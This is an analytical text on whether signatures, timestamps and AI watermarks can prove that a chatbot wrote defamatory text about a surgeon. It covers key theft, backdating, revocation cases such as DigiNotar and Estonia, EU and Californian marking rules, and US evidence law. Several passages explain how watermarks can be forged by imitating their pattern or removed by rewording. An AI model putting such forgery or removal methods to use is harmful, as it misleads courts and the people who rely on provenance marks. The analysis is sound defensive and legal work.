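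Later editions of X.509 renamed the flag "contentCommitment". ITU-T (2012), the UN telecommunications body that publishes the standard, says the flag is for signatures intended to show that the signer commits to the content. The old name is deprecated but permitted, and the signer may still use outside facts to disclaim the commitment. Ellison (2003) objected in *Non-repudiation* that the new wording still treated what a key does as what a person does. According to the Auckland slides, nobody can now tell which of three meanings a given program uses.

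Under one ITU-T rule, signing software that can't determine whether the signer intends to commit to the content should use a certificate with the ordinary "digitalSignature" flag, which covers only origin and integrity. This rule fits chatbots well because the provider's software signs whatever PDF a user asks for, and it can hardly determine whether the provider stands behind an accusation against a surgeon.

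McCullagh and Caelli (2000), in *Non-repudiation in the digital environment*, argued that lawyers and engineers used "non-repudiation" to mean different things. Under the engineers' definition, the key's owner either had to prove a forgery, which reversed the rule for handwritten signatures, or could not deny the signature at all. For paper documents, having a witness watch the signing guards against false denials, but a certificate authority is not a witness because it takes no part in the signing.

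McCullagh and Caelli did not think restoring the paper rule would be enough. If a virus may have used the key, the owner can't prove the signature was forged and the other side can't prove it was genuine, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses. Their remedy was to sign only on computers with independently tested security. For an AI provider, the closest equivalent to a witness would be a log of every signing request on a system that the provider's own staff can't edit.

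Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, recommends separating two senses of non-repudiation. "Technical non-repudiation" is the assurance that a particular private key made a signature. "Legal non-repudiation" concerns how well someone can establish who possessed or controlled that key. These match the second and third links in Calder's chain, and a signature check helps only with the technical kind. Shirey adds that a non-repudiation service doesn't stop anyone from denying a message.

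Slaw's *The Myth of Non-Repudiation* (2012), a column in a Canadian legal magazine, argues for dropping the term "non-repudiation". Even someone who admits signing can plead duress, mistake or incapacity, so a document becomes impossible to repudiate only when a court rules that it is. One definition that NIST, the American standards agency, lists is similarly cautious. It describes a service that helps people determine whether a given entity signed a message.

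### A signature from before the theft

The hardest cases involve a signature that appears to be older than the theft. Imagine this sequence for the letter about Calder:

1. The letter's signature gives day 5 as the date of signing.
2. On day 10, a thief copies the provider's private key.
3. On day 20, the provider discovers the theft and the certificate authority revokes the certificate.
4. On day 30, Calder checks the letter for the first time.

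The provider's software may have signed the letter on day 5, or the thief may have signed it on day 25 after setting the computer's clock back to day 5. The signature is mathematically correct in both cases because the same key made it. The date doesn't show which happened, because whoever has the key can choose the date the software writes.

If the court rejected every signature from a revoked key, the provider could disown years of genuine files by reporting a theft. But if it accepted every signature dated before day 20, the thief could get forgeries accepted by backdating them.

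The problem gets worse with time because an authority normally stops listing revoked certificates once they have expired. ITU-T warns that people who check a signature after that can't rely on the lists to learn of a compromise. If Calder first checks the letter three years later, the certificate may have been revoked and then dropped from the list when it expired.

### What a timestamp can establish

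The solution is to get the date from someone who doesn't have the signing key. Under RFC 3161, the internet standard for timestamps, the provider's software hashes the signature and sends the hash to a timestamping authority. The authority adds the time, signs the two together with its own key and returns the result, without ever seeing the letter. Later, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the signature existed at that time.

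A timestamp therefore gives only the latest possible date for a signature. If a thief got the key on day 10, a timestamp from day 6 rules the thief out. But a genuine signature made on day 5 and first timestamped on day 25 looks exactly like one the thief forged on day 25.

To establish the earliest date a letter could have been signed, the signer can get a timestamp for its content and include it in what they sign, since the signature can't be older than the timestamp inside it. IETF's *CMS Advanced Electronic Signatures (CAdES)*, a signature format, has separate fields for this kind of timestamp and for the signer's own statement of the time.

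The European standards body ETSI has turned this reasoning into a procedure for software in *Procedures for Creation and Validation of AdES Digital Signatures* (2021). The result can be passed, failed or indeterminate. The table shows the results for the letter, assuming that the signature is mathematically correct and that the checking software has a record of the certificate being revoked on day 20.

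| Independent evidence of time | What it establishes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | The signature could be from any day up to the check | Indeterminate |
| Timestamp on the signature, day 6 | Somebody signed before the theft | Passed |
| Timestamp on the signature, day 15 | Somebody signed before the revocation, but perhaps after the theft | Passed |
| Timestamp on the signature, day 25 | The signature could be from before or after the revocation | Indeterminate |
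| Timestamp on the content, inside the signature, day 22 | Somebody signed after the revocation | Failed |

The software would accept a letter the thief signed on day 15, or at any other time between the theft on day 10 and the revocation on day 20. The letter's timestamp would be accurate, and the software compares it with the date of revocation, not the date of the theft. A revocation list can also give an earlier date from which the key is suspect, but that date usually comes from the key's owner. By falsely saying that the theft happened on day 4, the provider could cast doubt on a letter it had really signed on day 5. A court should therefore ask for access records or other evidence of when the theft took place.

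An indeterminate result means that the software lacks some information, not that it has found a forgery. Calder may be able to supply that information from elsewhere. If the hospital's email server recorded the letter's arrival on day 7, the provider could no longer blame the letter on a theft that happened on day 10. Some parts of the procedure can't return an indeterminate result. The test of a file's format gives only passed or failed, according to ETSI's *Disposition of Comments EN 319102 1v0120* (2015), a record of the drafting.

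EU law also refers to this procedure, in the 2025 *List of reference standards and specifications for qualified validation services*, which sets rules for businesses that check qualified signatures and seals. But the procedure leaves many choices to a validation policy, as the Slovenian standards institute notes in its edition (SIST, 2024). Two experts with different policies could get different results for the same letter, so each should state which policy they used.

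A thief could also steal the timestamping authority's key and issue backdated timestamps. RFC 3161 suggests that the authority log every timestamp it issues, or that the signer get timestamps from two authorities so that a thief would need both keys.

### How C2PA handles theft and expiry

Content Credentials use most of this system. A manifest with a trusted timestamp can stay valid even if the certificate authority later revokes the signer's certificate. C2PA can also limit a revocation to signatures from a certain period, so genuine files signed before a key was stolen can stay valid.

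C2PA recommends that the signing software also store the certificate's status, a statement from the issuer that the certificate was still good. In the example, the issuer would still have reported the certificate as good on day 12, because nobody had noticed the theft yet. The stored status is good evidence that the issuer had not revoked the certificate, but it does little to show that the provider still had sole control of the key.

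A camera without an internet connection can't get a timestamp when it takes a picture. C2PA lets the owner add one later, as long as the certificate has not expired. If nobody does, the manifest becomes invalid when the certificate expires. ETSI's procedure would usually classify such a signature as indeterminate, which is a fairer description of an unaltered file whose certificate has expired. A lawyer who sees "invalid" on a three-year-old letter should find out whether the software detected a change or only an expired certificate.

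Some certificates cannot be revoked. If the key for one is stolen, C2PA may have to remove the authority behind that certificate from its Trust List, which invalidates every manifest that depends on the authority, including those of companies unconnected to the theft. To limit the damage, C2PA advises companies not to use one key for several products.

Another way to limit the damage from theft is to use each key only once. An internet draft by Housley (2026) and a co-author describes certificates that each cover a single document. The software creates a new key, signs once and destroys the key. These certificates typically have no expiry date and no revocation mechanism, since no key remains that a thief could later use to backdate a signature. A thief who takes over the signing service can still request new signatures, so the provider would have to protect the service.

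### What a watermark could offer instead

The watermark in the forum post carries no date, and providers don't publish a list of compromised watermark keys. A provider also can't destroy a watermark key after use, because its detector needs the key to recognise old texts.

The provider could still date its keys by changing the key every month and having an outside authority timestamp a hash of each new one. It would also need to tell people which month's key a text matched. A match with the June key would mean that nobody had written the post before the provider created that key, and the newspaper's timestamped copy would show the latest date the post could have been written. If the newspaper had timestamped the post on 12 June and a thief took the provider's keys in July, the theft could not explain the mark. The detector would need a stricter threshold because it would have more keys to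 try.

The provider could also publish when each key was in use and whether, and since when, it has been compromised. A detector could then return something like ETSI's third result. If a post carries a stolen key's mark and has no reliable date, the detector should report that the pattern is present but the text may be from after the theft.

This works less well against forgers who imitate the pattern, because their kind of forgery has no equivalent of day 10. An outsider collects marked texts over weeks or months until they have enough to produce a passable imitation, and the provider would not know when they reached that point. The earliest defensible date might be the day the provider first released text marked with that key, which would cast doubt on everything the key had ever marked.

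ISO/IEC's standard contains a better model for marks made with a secret key. It allows such evidence, known as a secure envelope, but assigns the job of making it to an evidence-generating authority. Text watermarks have no such authority, and in Calder's case the defendant makes the mark, checks it and decides whether to declare the key compromised. An independent body could at least keep sealed copies of the keys and the record of their dates, but it could not replace the provider entirely, because the provider's servers need the key to write marked text.

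### DigiNotar's false certificates

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority for websites and electronic signatures. An intruder broke into its network in June 2011 and used its systems to issue at least 531 false certificates, including one that covered Google's websites. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it could find, but it didn't warn the public or the Dutch government. The Google certificate worked until 29 August. By then, somebody had used it against people at about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, leaving their private connections to Google open to interception.

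The security company Fox-IT found that the intruder had tampered with the logs, so DigiNotar could not produce a complete list of the false certificates. An authority can't individually revoke a certificate it doesn't know about. Browser makers therefore stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and the Dutch government did the same on 3 September, although many of its websites relied on the company.

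This protected the public, but it also affected every customer with a genuine certificate. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands at the government's request, so that Dutch organisations could replace their certificates. Software could now reject the signature on a contract signed in May, before the break-in. A timestamp from another authority would have been good evidence that the signature predated the break-in, but a person might have had to explain this to a judge, because the software no longer recognised the certificate's issuer.

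In mid-September, the Dutch telecommunications regulator ended DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of qualified certificates, and on 20 September a court declared the company bankrupt. DigiNotar had kept quiet about the breach for almost six weeks, whereas eIDAS later gave providers 24 hours to report one.

### Estonia's identity cards

Estonians use the chip in their identity cards to sign documents with the same legal effect as a handwritten signature. At the end of August 2017, researchers told the authorities about a flaw in the software that created the keys on about 750,000 cards. The keys were less random than they should have been, so an attacker could calculate a private key from the public one without stealing anything. The researchers estimated that the computing time to calculate one key of the length used on the cards would cost roughly $20,000 to $40,000.

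Estonia closed its public database of keys and announced the problem in early September, while engineers prepared a fix. On 3 November it suspended the certificates of about 760,000 cards. People could update their cards until the end of March 2018, after which the authorities revoked the remaining certificates.

The Estonian authorities knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw, but hundreds of thousands of people could not sign electronically until they updated their cards. Signatures made before the suspension stayed valid. Estonian signature files normally include outside confirmation of the time and of the certificate's status, so a forger who calculated someone's key in 2018 could not easily pass off a new signature as one from 2016.

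That protection didn't cover the three years before the announcement. The cards had contained the weakness since October 2014, and someone who discovered it early could have made forgeries with real timestamps from that period. Estonia accepted this risk, presumably because each forgery would have been expensive and there was no sign of any. A court could reason the same way about an old watermark, but some image watermarks are far cheaper to copy than an Estonian key was to break.

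In 2018, Estonia's police sued the cards' manufacturer, Gemalto, for €152 million over a different fault. They alleged that Gemalto had created some private keys outside the cards, although the contract required the chip to create them. Copies of keys created that way might remain outside the card, so the cardholder could not be sure of having the only one. The two sides settled in 2021 for €2.2 million.

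### Who decides that a key is no longer trustworthy

Revocation destroyed DigiNotar's business and forced Estonia to disrupt its own public services. As with Nikon, that harm makes it unlikely that either invented its security problem.

If an AI provider facing a lawsuit declares a watermark key compromised, most of its customers will notice nothing, but everyone who relies on that key's mark to prove where a text came from will have a weaker case. The provider may be telling the truth, but a judge should ask whether an outsider has examined the evidence of the compromise. If an independent body ruled on such declarations, honest providers would benefit too, because people would have less reason to suspect them.

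### When the algorithm itself is weak

A stolen key affects one signer, whereas a weakness in a signature algorithm can affect everyone who uses it, including the authorities that issue certificates and timestamps. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and, in the companies' words, "have always existed".

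Anthropic and OpenAI say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public. The findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer algorithms that use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, and they plan to move their systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed the discovery two days earlier. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He declined to name the algorithms or to say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The companies will not publish their methods (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic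 say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). The public therefore cannot tell whether the findings affect Content Credentials, timestamps or any watermark.

A provider that cited the announcement to disown Calder's letter would be making a very general denial. It would need to show that the letter's signature used an affected algorithm and that somebody could have exploited the weakness when the letter appeared. While the details are secret, Calder would find it just as hard to prove the opposite. Anthropic and OpenAI both attach Content Credentials to some of their outputs, so either could be the defendant in such a case and also one of the few organisations that know the details. A court might have to appoint an expert who could see them in confidence.

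### Renewing evidence in time

Standards for long-term archives include a method for keeping old signatures useful after an algorithm fails. The reasoning is the same as in the backdating example, with the algorithm's failure in place of the theft. Suppose the provider signs a letter in 2026, and both the signature and its timestamp use algorithm A. In 2027, while A still appears secure, an archive gets a second timestamp that uses a stronger algorithm, B. The second timestamp covers the letter, its signature, the first timestamp and the records of the certificate's status.

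Somebody who breaks A in 2030 can forge a signature and a timestamp that both appear to be from 2026, but not a 2027 timestamp that uses B. The archived letter has that second timestamp, so its signature must have existed by then, when forging A was still impractical. Before B becomes weak, the archive adds a third timestamp with a newer algorithm, and so on.

To check such a file, the software starts with the newest timestamp, which must still be secure today. That timestamp proves that everything it covers existed by a certain date, so the software can check the timestamp before it against what was secure on that date. ETSI (2018) has separate steps for extracting these proofs of existence and for validating past certificates and signatures. C2PA likewise allows people to add more timestamps to a manifest over the years.

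Renewal takes more work when the hash function is weak. A timestamp covers only a hash of the letter, so if someone can make two different letters with the same hash, the old timestamp fits both. The archive then has to hash the original letter again with a stronger function and timestamp the new hash, which it can't do if it kept only the old hash.

The archive also has to act before anyone can exploit the weakness, but that deadline is uncertain because a forger may know of a weakness years before the public does. If the archive renews a file that is already a forgery, the new timestamps will preserve the forgery just as they would a genuine file. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) warns that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to, so archives that plan to renew their evidence only once a decade may be too late.

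Calder can preserve her evidence without the provider's help. Her lawyer can get a new timestamp for the signed letter, ideally one that uses a post-quantum algorithm, and store it with the original file and the certificate records. Nobody can renew the watermark in the forum post, because it consists of the words themselves. But the lawyer can timestamp an exact copy of the post and the newspaper's detector report, and renew those timestamps for as long as the case lasts.

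## How AI marks fare under marking laws and rules of evidence

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer generative AI in the European Union to mark their systems' outputs so that they are "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Companies that breach the duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

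The Act doesn't specify which marks to use. Independent experts filled in the details in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published in June 2026. Providers choose whether to sign the Code, and following it is not conclusive evidence that they comply with the Act. But the Commission expects future enforcement to focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, so the Code is a good guide to the marks courts will see.

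### Two layers of marking

Signatories to the Code accept that no single technique currently meets all four requirements for most content. They must therefore use two layers, signed metadata and an invisible watermark, for images, audio, video and text inside a file such as a PDF. Free-form text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough. Very short text needs no mark, but text over 200 tokens does, even though detection may be less reliable than for very long text.

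If the provider in Calder's case had signed the Code, the PDF letter should carry a signature and a watermark, and the forum post of about 400 tokens should carry a watermark. A missing signature or watermark would then be informative, as in the earlier example of a signed letter without a watermark.

The marking duty exempts AI that only assists with standard editing. Edwards (2026) points out in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* that the exemption doesn't forbid providers from marking edited text. An accusation written by a person and tidied up by a chatbot can therefore lawfully carry a watermark.

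Signatories must also keep their private signing keys confidential and use their certificates securely. Unlike EU law on qualified seals, the Code does not require certified hardware or regular outside audits. It also makes an exception where secure handling is impossible, for example when a model runs on the user's own computer. A user who can extract the signing key from such software can sign anything with it, so an expert should find out whether the key used to make a signature ever left the provider's servers.

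### Tests for a false origin

The Code covers forgery under the heading of robustness. Signatories must assess how well their marks withstand being copied, removed, regenerated or modified. They must also measure whether their tools can detect when someone has altered a mark "to misrepresent the origin of the content". This second requirement would cover a forger who moves a watermark from one picture to another. It less clearly covers someone who learns a watermark's pattern and writes a new text with it, because that person has not altered a genuine mark.

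The Code sets no passing score for these tests. Each company chooses which attacks it considers plausible and, until recognised benchmarks exist, reports results on its own benchmarks. It may invite independent experts to attack the mark but doesn't have to. A company could test its text watermark thoroughly against rewording but only briefly against forgery, and still argue that it had followed the Code.

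The tests could still help Calder, because signatories must document how they comply and give the authorities that documentation on request. A provider that tells a court its mark is easy to forge would have to explain why it told a regulator the mark was robust. If the documentation includes no forgery test, Calder's lawyer can ask what evidence the provider has that the mark is easy to forge.

### Access to detectors and signed results

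The public must normally have free access to detectors for content that reaches the public, though some small providers may charge for heavy use. The Code allows an exception for detectors of watermarks in free-form text, because weak results could mislead people. Until more reliable methods become standard, companies may restrict those detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers. The list is not exhaustive, but it doesn't mention private claimants or their lawyers, so Calder may need the newspaper, or an expert witness who qualifies as a researcher, to run the check for her.

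Whoever runs the check can ask for the result as a digitally signed file, which must include at least a hash of the submitted content, an identifier for the detector and a timestamp. The signed file is much better than the screenshots in the disputes over Google's detector, because the provider can't later deny that its tool gave this answer for this exact text. The newspaper still needs to keep its own copy of the post, because the Code requires the company to delete submitted content immediately after the check, and the post can't be reconstructed from the hash.

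The signed file doesn't have to include the score, the threshold or the number of keys the detector tried. Without these, an expert can confirm that the result was positive but can't work out how strong it was. Calder should ask for them at the same time. The company must keep old marks detectable when it replaces a detector, so a second test should still be possible during a lawsuit.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together, for instance through a service that sends one query to several companies. This would help someone who doesn't know which provider to suspect. But each extra detector, like each extra key, adds another chance of an accidental match.

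### A duty to mark without a presumption of origin

Article 50(2) requires a mark to show that content is artificial, but not to name the provider. The Code encourages signatories to add the provider's name, the system's name and a timestamp to the metadata. Even without a name, a match from a detector that recognises only one provider's watermark points to that provider in practice.

California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on the same day as the EU duty, goes further. It applies to providers whose systems have more than a million monthly visitors or users. A hidden mark must give the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, where this is technically feasible and reasonable. Each provider must also offer a free detector. The duties to mark and detect apply only to images, video and audio, although Edwards describes the Act as covering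 text. They would not apply to the post about Calder.

California law requires the mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as this is technically feasible. This standard concerns removal, so a mark such as ClusterMark might meet it and still be easy to forge.

Neither law requires a court to presume that marked content came from the provider whose mark it carries. Both leave that question to the ordinary rules of evidence. If the provider had illegally failed to mark its outputs, a regulator could fine it, but the breach wouldn't prove that its model wrote the post.

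Edwards compares a watermark with the record of who keeps a vehicle. The law uses such records as "evidential crutches", even though the registered keeper may not have been driving at the time of an accident. She warns that such crutches can do harm if courts and platforms rely on them for more than they can support. She is particularly worried that platforms will treat the presence or absence of a mark as evidence that content is deceptive or unlawful.

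The comparison also suggests a limited rule. Legislators could require the company whose mark appears on a harmful text to search its records and explain what it finds, much as the authorities might ask a vehicle's keeper who was driving. This duty would not make the company responsible for the text.

### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) contains duties and presumptions of this kind. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A chatbot already on the market before then normally stays under the old rules.

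The directive probably wouldn't help Calder with her main complaint. It compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover damage to a reputation, or a lost salary without one of those injuries. She might have a claim if the accusation made her ill, but she would still have to show that a defect in the product caused it.

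A better example is a patient who is hospitalized after following a marked text that recommended ten times the safe dose of a medicine. The provider could object that the directive's recitals exclude information, such as the contents of an e-book, from the definition of a product. The patient could answer that the defective product is the AI system, not the text. No court has decided which side is right under the new directive.

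Article 9 could give the patient access to the provider's records. A claimant whose evidence makes a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. A positive detector result would probably help make the claim plausible, even if the provider could show that people had forged similar marks. The patient could then seek stronger evidence, such as key records, forgery tests and any stored output.

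Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but adds several rebuttable presumptions. The court presumes that a product is defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred;
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use.

The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. None of these rules requires the court to presume that a marked text came from the company's model. The patient could argue that the text's origin is part of the causal link, but the article concerns the link between a defect and the damage. A missing mark would probably not count as a breach of a relevant safety rule either, because marking is meant to prevent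 deception rather than overdoses.

### Logs that the defendant keeps

An expert could confirm or refute a mark more directly with a provider's log than with any calculation, by comparing the post with the model's original wording and perhaps with the prompt.

European rules don't guarantee that such a log exists. Under the Code, logging is an optional addition to the two layers of marking. A company that chooses to log for this purpose may record only outputs, must delete them after a limited period and must give users control over what it stores. The Code contains no general commitment to keep prompts. If the company lets users switch off logging, someone planning to libel a surgeon could do so before asking for the text.

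One objection to relying on logs is that the accused party keeps them. A provider could, dishonestly or by accident, delete the matching entry, search for the wrong phrase or report that it found nothing. A claimant without access to the system can't tell these cases apart.

Providers could make their logs easier to trust. At the end of each day, the software could compute one hash from all the day's entries and have an outside authority timestamp it. An expert could later check whether anyone had added, changed or removed an entry after the timestamp. The hash wouldn't reveal users' conversations to the public. The expert's check wouldn't detect outputs that the software had never logged, and the provider would have to make lawful deletions in a way that the expert could verify.

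In an American case too, Calder's lawyer should write to the provider as soon as the detector gives a positive result and ask it to preserve its records. A federal judge may tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party had a duty to preserve them and destroyed them to deprive the other side of their use. Routine deletion after 30 days would not normally meet that test.

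### Getting the result admitted

Rule 901 sets a low bar for showing that an item is what a party claims it is. Rule 702, which covers expert witnesses, sets a higher one. The party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient data and reliable methods and the expert applied those methods reliably to the case.

Federal courts often judge reliability using five factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. The factors are flexible, and a method doesn't have to satisfy all five. They give different results for Calder's two documents.

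| Daubert factor | Signed PDF letter | Watermark in the forum post |
|---|---|---|
| Can others test the method? | Yes, with the public key | Only with the secret key or access to the detector |
| Has it had peer review? | Researchers have studied the signature methods for decades | Yes for the published designs, but not necessarily for a company's own settings |
| What is its error rate? | Practically no accidental matches; nobody knows how often people misuse signing systems | Testers can measure accidental matches; nobody knows how often people forge marks |
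| Do standards govern its use? | Yes, for signing and checking | None for using a detector in court |
| Do specialists generally accept it? | Yes, as a check on origin and integrity | In research, but not yet in forensic practice |

*86% fake*, by the law firm Kennedys, notes that a party could use Rule 702 to challenge a proprietary deepfake detector that produces a confidence score without an audit trail. A company's watermark detector could face the same challenge. In Calder's case, though, the company that built the detector and withheld the details would be the one raising the challenge. A judge might respond by ordering the company to disclose them.

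Rule 702 clearly applies if Calder calls an expert. It is less clear what happens if a journalist who knows nothing about watermarks testifies that the detector gave a positive result. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes this gap for AI evidence in general. A certificate under Rule 902(13) can establish that a computer produced an output, but not that the output is reliable.

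### The rule that has not arrived

The federal judiciary's proposed Rule 707 would close the gap by applying the main requirements of Rule 702 to machine evidence that a party offers without an expert. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, and public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026.

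Many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. On 7 May 2026, the committee narrowed the draft to artificial intelligence but decided not to publish the new version yet. Under that version, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced its result. Other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate, could be enough in exceptional circumstances.

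LCJ, a lobby group for companies and defence lawyers, says in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needs the rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Courts therefore still have to apply the existing rules.

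Even the revised draft might not cover every mark. It defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. A detector that learned from examples to classify texts probably fits. A program that counts green tokens is more like a calculator, so it fits less well, and a signature check fits even less well. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should ask what records a system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access. Those questions would be useful even for marks the draft doesn't cover.

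The law professor Jeffrey Bellin proposes a different solution, described in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating in court what another person told them. Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing exceptions to decide which ones to admit. American courts don't treat a party's own statement as hearsay when the other side offers it. If a judge regarded the detector's result as the provider's own statement, Calder might be able to use it even under Bellin's approach.

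The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) on deepfakes and is holding it in reserve. Under the draft, a party that calls an item an AI fabrication would first have to present evidence of fabrication. If it did so, the other side would have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. Furman explains that a broad claim of "deepfake" should not be enough to start an inquiry.

Calder's dispute differs slightly because the provider claims that somebody forged the mark on a post, not that the post itself is a deepfake, but the same reasoning applies. The committee's note cites *United States v. Peterson*, in which an appeal court upheld a judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily people can fake text messages. The demonstration had no connection with the messages in that case. A provider that wants to show the jury how to forge a watermark should expect the same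 objection unless it can connect the method with the disputed post.

### Three watermarks against the Daubert factors

Tamim and Khan tested whether text watermarks could satisfy the Daubert factors. They used open versions of three watermarks: the green list, a simpler scheme whose list never changes, and SynthID-Text. For each watermark, they generated 30 texts of 50 tokens, then had a small language model reword them repeatedly. They kept 846 rewordings that stayed close to the original meaning.

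| Result | Green list | Fixed list | SynthID-Text, open version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked texts the detector missed before any rewording | 21 of 30 (70%) | 25 of 30 (83%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Unmarked human texts wrongly flagged after rewording | 0 of 237 | 0 of 237 | 10 of 184 (5.4%) |
| Rewordings of detected texts that lost the mark | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 |

Tamim and Khan conclude that each watermark fully meets only two of the five factors, testability and peer review. All three watermarks fail on error rates and standards, and only partly meet general acceptance. Tamim and Khan object that the error rates are high and change with the model, the settings and the amount of rewording. An expert therefore can't quote a stable rate for the text in dispute.

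The results justify caution about short texts but don't transfer well to the post about Calder. A text of 50 tokens is far below the Code's limit of 200 and about an eighth as long as the post. Tamim and Khan also tested an open implementation of SynthID-Text, not Google's own system, at one fixed threshold. Only nine green-list texts had a detectable mark before rewording, so the 100 failures come from repeated attacks on those nine.

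The study tests whether a mark can be removed, not whether it can be forged. Tamim and Khan imagine a defence lawyer who rewords the disputed text until the detector no longer flags it, and ask what the judge should do. The judge could reasonably reply that the lawyer has tested a different text. A mark found in the original text is no less genuine because someone could have removed it.

Edwards expects lawyers to make this kind of argument anyway. After Anthropic announced its text watermark, the developer Guillaume Meyer released a tool and said it removes the watermark. Edwards predicts that lawyers will cite such tools to cast doubt on watermarks generally. She also worries about lower-court judges who have no budget for forensic experts and no training in the subject.

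The Academy of Experts' *AI Watermarking and Expert Evidence* distinguishes the source of an expert witness's words from the source of the opinion. A mark in an expert's report could come from a grammar check or from an AI system that formed the conclusion. The mark can't show which, but it gives the other side's lawyer a reason to ask how the expert used AI. Calder's lawyer could ask the same question about the accusation if anyone identifies the poster.

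### From error rates to legal thresholds

A likelihood ratio, a standard measure of the strength of evidence, is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the other is true. The detector for the open version of SynthID-Text flagged 20 percent of marked texts and 5.4 percent of unmarked ones, a ratio of about 3.7, so a positive result would be only weak evidence. For the green list, zero errors in 237 texts is compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.6 percent, and at 1.6 percent the ratio would be about 19.

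Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI*, try to match such figures to legal standards. They propose, as a starting point, that a court should admit an item under Rule 901 if the ratio is at least 10. The rule itself contains no number.

One study tested signed metadata and three image watermarks, separately and in combination, on AI-generated images, audio and video. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, the combined check detected 99.9 percent of unaltered files, 92 percent after ordinary processing such as compression, 78 percent after another model had regenerated the file, and 41 percent after deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Signed metadata alone detected no files once processing had stripped it. The study concludes that the combined check supports admission in every case except after deliberate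 removal attempts, where admission is contestable.

Their published formula doesn't support that conclusion. For domestic courts, it assigns a weight of 0.6 to signed metadata, 0.3 to watermarks and 0.1 to proof of which model ran. A file with perfect scores on all three gets a combined score of 1 − (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.748. Their procedure then divides 0.748 by 0.252 to get a ratio of about 3, so no file could reach 10 with these weights. They also left stolen signing keys out of their tests because cryptography alone can't defend against them, but a provider that denies a valid signature is likely to claim that its key was stolen.

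### What a small chance of forgery does to the evidence

An example with invented numbers shows why forgery matters so much more than accidental error. Suppose the detector finds 90 percent of the texts of this length that the provider's model writes, and flags one in a million unrelated texts by chance. If nobody forges marks, the likelihood ratio for a positive result is

0.9 / 0.000001 = 900,000

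Now suppose that, if the model did not write the post, there is a 1 percent chance that a forger was at work, and that forgers succeed 80 percent of the time. The probability of a positive result without the model is then

(0.01 × 0.8) + (0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.008

and the ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.008, or about 112. Almost all of the 0.008 comes from the forger. If the company improved its detector so that it made one accidental error in a billion, the ratio would still be about 112.

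To turn the ratio into a probability, a court also needs a starting estimate from the other evidence. Multiplying the starting odds by the ratio gives the new odds. The table uses starting estimates of 50 percent and 5 percent.

| Chance of a forger, if the model did not write the post | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model wrote it, starting from 50% | Starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
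| None | 900,000 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
| 1% | About 112 | 99% | 86% |
| 10% | About 11 | 92% | 37% |
| 50% | About 2 | 69% | 11% |

If the starting estimate is 5 percent, Calder would meet the ordinary civil standard with a 1 percent chance of a forger but not with a 10 percent chance. So the two sides could agree completely about how the detector works and still disagree about the result.

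Nobody has measured the chance that someone forged the watermark, so the court would have to estimate it from the circumstances, such as the poster's motive. A poster with a grudge against the provider had a reason to imitate its chatbot's watermark, but one who only wanted to ruin Calder had no obvious reason to, because most readers can't check it. The date matters too, because forgery becomes more likely once somebody releases a tool that an unskilled person can use.

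Forgers' success rate is easier to study. In the experiments, it ranged from almost zero to 100 percent, depending on the watermark and the forger's access. At a 1 percent chance of a forger, the ratio would rise from 112 to about 8,900 if tests showed that forgers succeeded against this provider's mark only 1 percent of the time.

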